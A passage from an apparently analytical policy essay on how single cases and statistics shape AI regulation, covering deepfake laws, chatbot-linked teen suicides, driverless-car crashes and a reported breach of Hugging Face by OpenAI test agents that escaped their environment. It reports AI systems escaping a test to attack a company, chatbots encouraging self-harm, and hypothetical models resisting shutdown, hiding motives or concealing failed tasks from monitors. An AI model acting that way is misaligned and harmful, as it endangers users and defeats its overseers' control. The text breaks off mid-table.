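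The 96 per cent figure is also a poor test of whether numbers can move legislators, because it is a proportion rather than a count of victims and could be the same for 100 deepfake videos as for 100,000. Similar percentages have since appeared in different claims. SVPA says more than 98 per cent of deepfakes are explicit, while *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of AI pornographic videos are non-consensual. One may be a garbled version of the other. A legislator who responded to a person rather than to these percentages would not necessarily have been ignoring good evidence about scale.

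### One scandal, two American bills

The Grok scandal probably affected the date of the Senate's January 2026 vote and little else, because the Senate had already passed the bill in 2024, before anyone had heard of the Grok images. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) nevertheless describes the vote as a response to the uproar. Dick Durbin, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, asked colleagues to imagine losing control over their own likeness. He also praised Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's House sponsor, who has been a victim herself.

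The scandal was not enough to get the bill through the House. In January the Speaker, Mike Johnson, told the Independent he was "certainly in favor of it", as Garcia reports in *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*. Ten months later the House still had not voted on the bill, and Johnson's office did not respond when CBS News asked why. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends.

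The same House had quickly passed the Take It Down Act, voting 409 to 2 in April 2025 (Miller, 2026, *Congressional Action Against Non-Consensual Deepfake Imagery*). Indifference to sexual deepfakes therefore can't explain why the DEFIANCE Act stalled, but other differences between the bills might. Melania Trump championed the Take It Down Act, while the House sponsor of the DEFIANCE Act is one of the best-known Democrats in the country. The DEFIANCE Act would also create a new kind of lawsuit, which some members may dislike. Garcia mentions Musk's renewed support for Republicans, which is a possible motive but not evidence that anyone blocked the bill on his behalf.

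Birkland's research concerns what gets onto the agenda, and the DEFIANCE Act illustrates why a bill that gets that far may not become law. A scandal can lead one chamber to vote for a bill without persuading the few people who control the other chamber's timetable.

### Why the EU ban is the strongest case

IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* says the British government sped up a part of its Data (Use and Access) Act that makes creating deepfakes a crime. That part was already written, so the Grok images could only make it take effect sooner.

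In the European Union, the images seem to have changed the content of the law as well. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a list of practices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify parts of the Act and postpone others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that this proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes.

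On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission for a ban on AI nudification apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Werner's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reports that they cited the images people had made with Grok. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the lead MEPs left the ban out of their first draft, and that the Commission considered the conduct already illegal. By the end of March, though, both Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had added a ban to their positions. The finished law appeared about six months after the MEPs' letter.

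Of these cases, the Grok scandal has the strongest claim to have caused a law. The original proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes, years of statistics had not put them on the banned list, and the ban's supporters cited Grok. The timing also helped, because the Omnibus happened to be open for amendment. MEPs would have found it much harder to act quickly if they had needed to wait for a new proposal. The Commission was also supposed to review the banned list every year, but it missed its first deadline in August 2025. A punctual review might have produced a similar ban without any scandal, though later.

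The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 569 votes in favour of the negotiating position in March, and the Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 in favour of the final text, with 174 abstentions. These votes are weak evidence of how strongly MEPs felt about the ban, because both were on the whole package, including long delays to other rules.

### Famous victims and unknown ones

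Celebrities and politicians have done the most to publicise these bills. On 17 November 2026, Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask for a House vote on the DEFIANCE Act. She said more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, then asked her audience to imagine how powerless a young girl would feel facing the same thing alone. This is a sensible argument because it uses her fame to draw attention to victims who are not well known. None of the laws or bills gives celebrities special rights.

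Celebrities do have more help using them. UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* (2026), relaying CNBC, says Loti AI, where Hilton is head of advocacy, found those images and helped remove more than 60,000. A schoolgirl without such a company may not know where the images are or who made them, and she can't sue someone she can't find. Under the DEFIANCE Act, courts could let her use a pseudonym and make the defendant pay her legal fees. But the act would create no liability for platforms, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. For many unknown victims, the 48-hour removal rule in the Take It Down Act is probably more useful, because they can use it without a lawyer or the culprit's name.

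Hilton also reported that her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women in Congress, or 53 per cent. This count may persuade legislators more than any national figure, because the victims are their colleagues. Under Freling's rule about personal relevance, a threat this close to legislators ought to make individual cases especially powerful. Victims in the House come from both parties. Nancy Mace, a Republican who supports the bill, told the Independent that she had just had a Grok image of herself taken down. Any sympathy this created among members had not led to a vote by early December.

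Hilton's claim that explicit deepfakes have victimised 50 million people calls for more caution. She works for a company that sells protection against such deepfakes, and CBS News gives no method for the estimate. The company's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but an official would want to know how the victims were counted.

### What the EU ban leaves out

The EU ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without their consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons, says the ban does not affect realistic, partially nude images if the intimate parts are covered. Many of the images that caused the scandal were of this kind. In March, Seck and Maier (2026) warned in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that pictures of women in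 bikinis would not necessarily fall under the proposed ban.

The political cases in the table show the gap most clearly. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News, relaying Politico) cites fake images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini as an example of what people made with Grok. Images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, in lingerie also circulated in 2026. Both women were prominent enough to make news across Europe, but making similar images now would probably not break the new ban. Other laws, such as data protection law, might apply.

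Silvia Semenzin, a digital violence researcher whom Soares interviewed, raises the related problem that an AI-generated image of a Muslim woman without her hijab may feel to the woman like a serious violation but isn't sexually explicit. Legislators could agree to draw the line at nudity partly because almost everybody recognises it as intimate, but the law left out people whose idea of exposure is different.

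The ban also adds least in the case that inspired it, Grok, where regulators mostly needed to enforce existing law. The EU's Digital Services Act already required large platforms such as X to assess the risks of new features and remove illegal content, and the Commission opened an investigation in January. Seck and Maier point out that the act does not apply to undressing apps that operate outside a covered platform. The new ban fills that gap.

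A narrower ban could have covered too little. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, criticises the UK government's plan to ban only apps whose primary purpose is to undress people in images. A company could avoid such a ban by calling undressing one feature among many. The ban would probably also miss Grok, which is a general chatbot. The EU avoided this problem by also covering systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, whatever their main purpose.

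The ban does not cover non-sexual harms. It applies to sexual audio, for instance, but not to the cloned voice that fooled Mrs Hale. Some places regulate political deception separately. Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act* counts 28 American states that require disclaimers on AI-generated political advertising, and more than 40 that have criminalised sharing intimate images without consent.

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay before the Grok scandal, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, so the scandal shouldn't be blamed for the postponement. Unlike a deepfake, an unfair rejection by an AI hiring system produces no picture to show a parliament, and the applicant may never learn that the system treated them unfairly.

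### Speech and enforcement

Musk dismissed Britain's threats against X as "any excuse for censorship", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. More careful critics support a ban but worry about how much it would cover. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the EU's plan but wanted it to exempt legitimate uses. The final text exempts cartoons, many artistic nudes, medical images and anything the person shown has explicitly agreed to.

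Those exemptions are easier to write than to build into software. Suppose an image editor receives a million requests a month to alter photographs of real people, and 1,000 of them are for forbidden images. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop 990 forbidden requests and 9,990 lawful ones. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever abusive requests are a small share of the total. Seck and Maier accept that no safeguard can block everything, and they want companies to explain their safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to test them.

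Semenzin thinks whoever made an image should have to prove that the subject consented, because victims shouldn't have to prove, after the image has spread, that they didn't. The law requires companies that offer tools for making intimate images to collect evidence of consent. But Seck and Maier warn that such checks could endanger the privacy of sex workers, who may have good reasons not to give an app their legal names. Keeping less information would protect them better but make consent harder to prove.

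Enforcement started slowly. In June, only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the AI market, and an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that it could not enforce the AI Act until the country passed its own law. When the ban took effect on 2 December, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator, and 11 countries had only temporary ones. A German think tank found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing sites.

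A count from the first day provides a baseline for judging the ban in a year, but it can't show that the ban has failed. Penalties of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover are large enough to matter to a big company, but may matter less to an anonymous website outside Europe. Also on the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. That may work better than pursuing each app separately, because many apps depend on a few large companies to reach users. The Commission is accepting comments on its guidelines for applying the ban until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have its final view of what the ban requires.

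## When has a single death or accident outweighed the rates?

Legislators who voted on deepfakes had seen victims but had few reliable figures. For chatbots and driverless cars, policymakers have had both widely known cases and published rates. Several teenagers killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and driverless cars have had accidents that made national news. These cases attracted far more attention than the rates. That was reasonable for chatbots, because the best-known rate doesn't measure harm. Whether it was reasonable for cars depended on what the accident revealed.

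### Three teenagers

Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. Sewell Setzer III died in 2024, aged 14, and Adam Raine in 2025, aged 16. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes the three cases. Juliana and Sewell used Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to artificial characters. Investigators who examined Juliana's phone found that chatbots had started sexual conversations with her, some of which she had asked them to stop. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, believes shame about this caused much of Juliana's distress. Sewell's parents allege that a chatbot groomed him over a long relationship. Adam confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which offered to help write his suicide note.

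Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, testified to a Senate committee in 2025. According to CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*, Raine, who had read six months of his son's chats, described how a homework helper became "a confidante, and then a suicide coach". Garcia described the last messages between her son and a chatbot that had acted as his girlfriend, and how she found him minutes later.

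These cases are better documented than most anecdotes because the chat logs preserve what the chatbot wrote. The logs can't show whether the child would have lived without it, which the parties dispute. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death, and its court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026, including Juliana's and Sewell's, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits alleging harm from chatbots, but their claims are unproven until a court rules on them.

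Advocates have also used the cases in arguments about other risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark brought up Garcia's son, Sewell, at a panel on human extinction. Sewell's death is relevant to Tegmark's complaint that the United States barely regulates AI companies, but it is not evidence about whether a future system could escape human control.

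### The laws that followed

| Measure | Some of what it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Requires a protocol for users who mention suicide, and lets injured people sue | Approved October 2025 |
| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Requires age checks or child protections for everyone, and limits children to two hours a day by default | Signed September 2026; duties begin in stages from 2027 |
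| New York's law on chatbots and minors | Bans chatbots from building emotional dependency in minors or encouraging self-harm | Signed October 2026; in force from January 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots solicit self-harm | Passed by a Senate committee in April 2026; awaiting a full Senate vote in late June |

SB 243 also required companies to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Less than a year later, Adam's Law replaced SB 243's duties towards minors with much stricter ones (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). For example, a chatbot may no longer remember a child's earlier conversations by default, with exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

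The families clearly influenced these measures. Adam's Law is named after him, and San Jose Inside's *Newsom Signs 13 New Laws to Protect Kids from Technology* reports that his mother, Maria, spoke at the signing. (It also states as fact that ChatGPT's coaching isolated him from his family, which OpenAI's denial leaves in dispute.) Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) gives Adam's story as one example of why the New York law targets humanlike behaviour. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says bereaved parents attended the GUARD Act's launch, and *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) mentions parents watching the committee vote six months later. Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, shared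 families' testimonials before that vote, which Medill, a university news service, records as 22 to 0. The unanimous vote doesn't show whether the testimonials changed anyone's mind.

The bill then slowed down. In late June, ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) said it was awaiting a Senate vote and argued that it would also keep minors away from useful tutors and coaches. Senators had competing proposals, including one reported in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, the House passed its own children's online safety package in June, and the Senate planned no legislative business from the start of its pre-election recess until 9 November. Like the DEFIANCE Act, these bills will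 lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January.

Juliana's mother had less say over a chatbot bill in Colorado, where she lives. A sponsor promised to consult her, but his office went silent for weeks and the bill appeared without her input. An anonymous source told NPR that Google worked on the bill with a local nonprofit. The final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, and a critic who spoke to NPR thinks ChatGPT could qualify for one. The sponsor says the exemptions protect ordinary commercial uses, such as researching how to fix a car.

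### What 0.15 per cent can't show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Governor Gavin Newsom had approved SB 243 two weeks earlier, and Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October. Legislators wrote both measures without OpenAI's estimate, so the three deaths didn't outweigh it. The Senate committee and the states that acted in 2026 could have considered the estimate, but it doesn't show whether chatbots cause suicides.

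OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the same 0.15 per cent by roughly 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people a week. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither concerns the chatbot's effect on these people. A chatbot that persuades distressed users to ring a friend and one that encourages them to keep their distress secret could both have 0.15 per cent of their users mention suicidal plans in a given week. The helpful one could even have a higher figure, if people in distress learned to turn to it.

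The percentage is also an uncertain measure of distress. OpenAI warns that a system searching for something rare has to tolerate false alarms to catch most real cases. It gives no error rates for its detector, but hypothetical ones show how a tiny error rate could inflate the count. Suppose 0.1 per cent of 800 million users, or 800,000 people, express suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 incorrectly, so two-fifths of the 1.2 million people flagged would be false alarms.

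Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's weekly users die at that rate, about 72,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT affects nobody. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 more deaths, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. In *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable for risks*, PerezUribe Guinassi reports that an advocate told North Carolina's Child Fatality Task Force of more than 25 deaths linked to chatbots. That count is far too small to show that users die more often than other people, but it can't show that they don't, because families, lawyers and reporters will not have found every case.

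Parents campaigning for regulation also cite figures. At a Washington rally covered by The National, Juliana's mother said 70 per cent of teenagers use these chatbots. The figure measures exposure, which helps show how much a harmful effect would matter if there were one.

To find out whether chatbots affect suicide risk, researchers would have to compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Random assignment would avoid this problem, but it would be unethical to assign children to a product that might endanger them. However, companies often introduce new safeguards, and OpenAI could choose at random which accounts get one first. If users consented, researchers could then compare later suicidal thoughts and hospital visits between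 the two groups. Deaths are so rare that a trial would need to follow about 18 million users in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in deaths. Such a trial would measure only the safeguard's effect, so the product could still be harmful even if the safeguard worked.

OpenAI's other figures concern the chatbot's replies, which are closer to what a regulator could control. In an automated test on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the new model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimates that substandard replies fell by 65 per cent in real use. But it doesn't give the rate before the change, so the share of substandard replies could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5, or from 1 per cent to 0.35. Whether a reply meets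 the standards is also a matter of judgment, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Adam's case shows how ChatGPT's replies to one person changed over time, which the weekly percentage leaves out. Somebody who discusses suicide with ChatGPT for six months adds only one person to each week's count, but Adam's father had the whole record. OpenAI acknowledges that long conversations have been particularly challenging for its safeguards, and it now reports over 95 per cent reliability on a set of difficult ones. An official could ask the company to fix this without knowing whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, because an offer to help a child write a suicide note is a fault even if it happens once, and preventing it has almost no downside for other users.

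### The woman under the Cruise car

One driverless-car accident revealed both a fault and a reason to distrust the operator's reports. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

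Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis.

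In a table of crash rates, the Cruise accident would have appeared as one injury crash started by a human driver, and the table would not have shown that the car had failed to recognise there was a person beneath it. If a human driver had made that mistake, we would have learned something about one driver, but Cruise's cars shared their software, and the company recalled 950 of them to change it. Once someone knows how to fix a fault, the comparison with human drivers matters less, because even a car that is safer than a human should not drag people along the road if an update can prevent it.

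The concealment mattered more, because companies supply many of the figures that regulators use to judge them. Suppose a company reports ten injury crashes in five million miles, or two per million, while human drivers have 2.8 per million. If the company reported only two-thirds of its crashes, the true number is 15, or three per million, and its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. One proven false report doesn't show that a company leaves out a third of its crashes, but it gives regulators good reason to stop relying on the reported rate until somebody has checked it.

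This reasoning applied to Cruise, not to driverless cars in general. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its California permits.

### The shop cat

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission district. Neighbours built a shrine to him. Jackie Fielder, an elected city supervisor, called for local voters to decide whether driverless cars could operate in their area.

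Waymo's researchers had already measured a rate to compare this with, using the company's first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of October 2023. They found about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. Over that distance, this is about four crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. Four is a small number, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The company's later analyses, which cover many more miles, have also found large reductions.

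If those early rates held, replacing ten million miles of Waymo journeys with human driving would mean about 28 injury crashes instead of six. KitKat's death doesn't justify accepting 22 more injury crashes. Human drivers also run over cats, and those deaths usually get no public memorial, so KitKat's death was not evidence that Waymo's cars are worse for animals.

Critics of Waymo still have some reasonable points. Waymo's own employees made the comparison, and the human figure depends on an estimate of how many crashes people never report. Injury rates don't include cats. They also can't be used to establish how often the cars kill people, because deaths are so rare. American roads have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death before anybody could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was lower.

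KitKat's death could also be useful evidence about a fault. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away, so, as in Cruise's accident, a car moved with a living thing beneath it. If Waymo's sensors can't detect a cat there, engineers should investigate whether they would detect a toddler, which a vote on banning the cars would not settle.

### Who does the counting

| | Chatbots and suicide | Driverless cars |
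|---|---|---|
| Best-known figure | Share of users who show signs of suicidal planning | Injury crashes per million miles |
| Who publishes it | OpenAI, using its own detector | Waymo, using crash reports that it must file |
| Comparison available | None that shows the product's effect | Human drivers in the same cities |
| What a case can add | What the chatbot wrote over several months | A fault in shared software, or a false report |

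The difference is partly due to regulation. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and police and insurers had been recording human drivers' crashes for decades. Chatbot companies have had no comparable duty, and most conversations leave no public record.

Most harms from AI resemble the chatbot column. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that several harms, such as scams and non-consensual images, are already occurring but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Counts of incidents in the news can give early warning, but they are a poor substitute for such data because coverage varies by subject and over time. Xavier concludes that governments should neither dismiss a harm because the data are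 incomplete nor claim more certainty than they have.

When a legislator has no trustworthy rate, a well-documented death may be the best evidence available. It can justify requiring both a cheap safeguard and the missing data. California had a chance to require both. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have made companies report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times a chatbot brought up suicide. A California State Assembly analysis also describes regular audits by outsiders.

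The final text of SB 243 doesn't require either count or any audits, although Adam's Law will introduce child-safety audits in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws*. From July 2027, SB 243 will instead make companies report how often they referred users to a crisis service. That number will rise if more users are in distress, if more people use chatbots, or if companies get better at noticing distress. A count of how often chatbots raised the subject of suicide would at least have measured the chatbots' own behavior.

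## When does alarm produce hasty or misdirected rules?

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident, and the suspension looked wise once Cruise admitted filing a false report. A fast response becomes an overreaction if its burdens far outweigh the reduction in risk, if it targets the last case instead of the class of similar cases, or if it displaces a better measure.

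Suppose that, after reading about Mrs Hale, the minister makes banks hold every large transfer by an older customer for a week. If this prevents £10 million of fraud a year but costs honest customers £30 million in collapsed house purchases and late fees, the rule costs too much. A rule that covered only callers who pretend to be grandchildren would cost honest customers little, but fraudsters could evade it by pretending to be nephews. And if banks paid for the delays by dismissing the staff who trace stolen money, total losses could rise even though the delays prevented some fraud.

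### How a cascade builds

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how public pressure for a rule can grow out of proportion to the evidence. Activists, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, publicise a striking event. People who know little about the risk take other people's apparent worry as evidence that it is serious, and start to worry too. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Their silence makes the worry look unanimous, which brings more coverage and makes the event easier to recall. Politicians then respond, which seems to further confirm that the risk is serious.

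The first part of this process can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose residents think a waste dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each has one private clue that points the right way two times in three. They give their opinions in turn. The first two get alarming clues and say the dump is dangerous. The third gets a reassuring clue, but the two alarming clues outweigh it, so she also says the dump is dangerous. Everyone after her agrees, because those two clues also outweigh any reassuring clue they get. A hundred worried residents may then be relying on only two clues. If the dump is safe, the first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine.

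One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried some 20,000 tons of chemical waste. A school and houses later went up beside it, and in the late 1970s the waste began to leak. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) retells a version in which officials monitored the chemicals and found the leaks too small to harm health. But a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours, and reporters took up the story. President Carter declared an emergency in 1978 and another in 1980, and hundreds of families moved away at public expense. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites across the country. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) includes Love Canal among its examples of governments neglecting probability under public pressure.

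Critics of this account think the residents of Love Canal were right to worry. The waste was real, nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk, and they couldn't measure it themselves. Some experts were worried too. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978 and advised pregnant women and small children to leave. Decades later, state researchers found roughly normal rates of death and cancer among former residents, but somewhat more premature births than expected among those who had lived closest to the canal.

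The evacuation and the Superfund law should be judged separately. Moving families away from a leaking dump while scientists assessed the danger was a defensible precaution. A national clean-up programme is harder to justify by what happened in one neighbourhood, because its value depends on how dangerous the other sites were and what else the money could have bought. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that campaigns of this kind sometimes benefit society.

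### A law after one murder

In July 1994 a neighbour with two previous convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Her parents hadn't known about his record. Three months later the state enacted Megan's Law, which requires sex offenders to register and the authorities to warn communities about those they consider dangerous. In 1996 Congress required every state to adopt some form of notification.

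Kristen Zgoba and three colleagues evaluated the New Jersey law in 2008 and found no demonstrable effect on sexual reoffending. The counties that answered their survey had spent about $3.9 million on it in the previous year. If preventing a murder is worth $10 million, preventing one every two and a half years would justify that annual spending, and a study of several hundred offenders couldn't detect an effect that rare. But the study is evidence against the large fall in reoffending that supporters had hoped for.

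The law also fits the single crime that prompted it better than it fits most child sexual abuse. Most people who sexually abuse children are relatives or acquaintances of the child, and many have no earlier conviction, so warning families about a convicted neighbour does little to protect children from them. In a 2011 study of 15 states, J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff found that registering offenders with the police seemed to reduce reoffending. Telling the public about them may have deterred some people from a first offence, but it seemed to make registered offenders more likely to reoffend, perhaps because the publicity made them lose jobs and housing.

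### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a congressional letter which says that OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week.

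On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls the breach the trigger. But the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. So the breach may explain the attention the bill got, and perhaps the day it was introduced, but almost certainly not its contents. Likewise, the Grok images may explain the attention the DEFIANCE Act got, but almost certainly not its contents.

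The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, run by companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Once DHS determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the previous year's revenue from covered systems for a company that just met the threshold.

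Very little of this would have helped with the breach. OpenAI couldn't have used a switch to stop an attack it hadn't noticed. The reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so with a week's delay in noticing, DHS might not have heard for 22 days. Most importantly, the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where people deliberately look for a system's faults. The breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) leaves open whether the bill would cover a similar incident. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the structured test when they reached outside servers, but the text is unclear on this point.

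The exemption has a sensible purpose. Without it, Anthropic's blackmail experiment could have produced hundreds of reportable incidents, and companies would have had a reason to test less. But the bill could instead exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test. As written, it may miss the whole class of incidents that alarmed Congress. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Lieu cited later hacks of other companies as a reason for urgency, and those hacks also came to light in disclosures about testing.

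### The case for a kill switch

The best argument for the bill is that a company ought to be able to turn off its own product, whatever goes wrong with it. That argument holds with or without the breach, and the duty falls on only a few rich companies. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu also argues that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down a dangerous model. It would be better to decide before an emergency who may give a shutdown order and who may challenge it.

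Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the practical objection that a capable model might resist by disabling the switch, hiding its motives or copying itself across the internet. A switch at the company's data centre wouldn't stop a copy running elsewhere, so the bill can't guarantee that a shutdown would work. But a company that can't shut down its own model should find out before an emergency, and a duty to maintain that ability would give it a reason to check.

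The power to order a shutdown is more troubling. Stan points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Only one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident has a minimum level of harm (ten deaths or $100 million in damage), although the sponsors describe a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. If an AI office assistant hid a failed task from its monitoring software, that could qualify under another kind. An order would have to be proportionate, but a company that appealed to DHS would have to obey in the meantime. A hospital or bank that relied on the model could lose it before any court ruled. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring serious harm, or a clear threat of it, before any full shutdown.

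Judged by the three criteria, the duty to keep a switch seems to impose little burden and to be broad enough to be worthwhile. The power to order shutdowns could do considerable harm if an administration abused it. The bill's main fault as a response to the July incident is that it targets released products, while the agents escaped from a test.

### Speed and caution in September

On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that America would lose the AI race to China if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session on AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he preferred to have lawmakers meet AI executives, while a fellow Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session. Johnson conflates how quickly Congress passes a rule with how much the rule would burden AI developers. Congress could pass a reporting requirement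 that barely slows anyone down in a special session, or a ban in an ordinary one.

Two days later, ten House members from both parties, including Lieu, urged the House to respond to the "warning shots" with laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. In their letter, they pointed out that Congress was relying on risky company tests and on whatever incidents the companies chose to report, which was a more relevant weakness than a missing switch. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

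The Senate came closer to acting hastily. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, sought the unanimous consent needed to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies operate it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that the mandate was so open-ended it might cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's question about scope deserved an answer before a vote, but Congress could have written a clear definition faster than it could complete a study.

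### Where the bills stood in early December

| Proposal | Main idea | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
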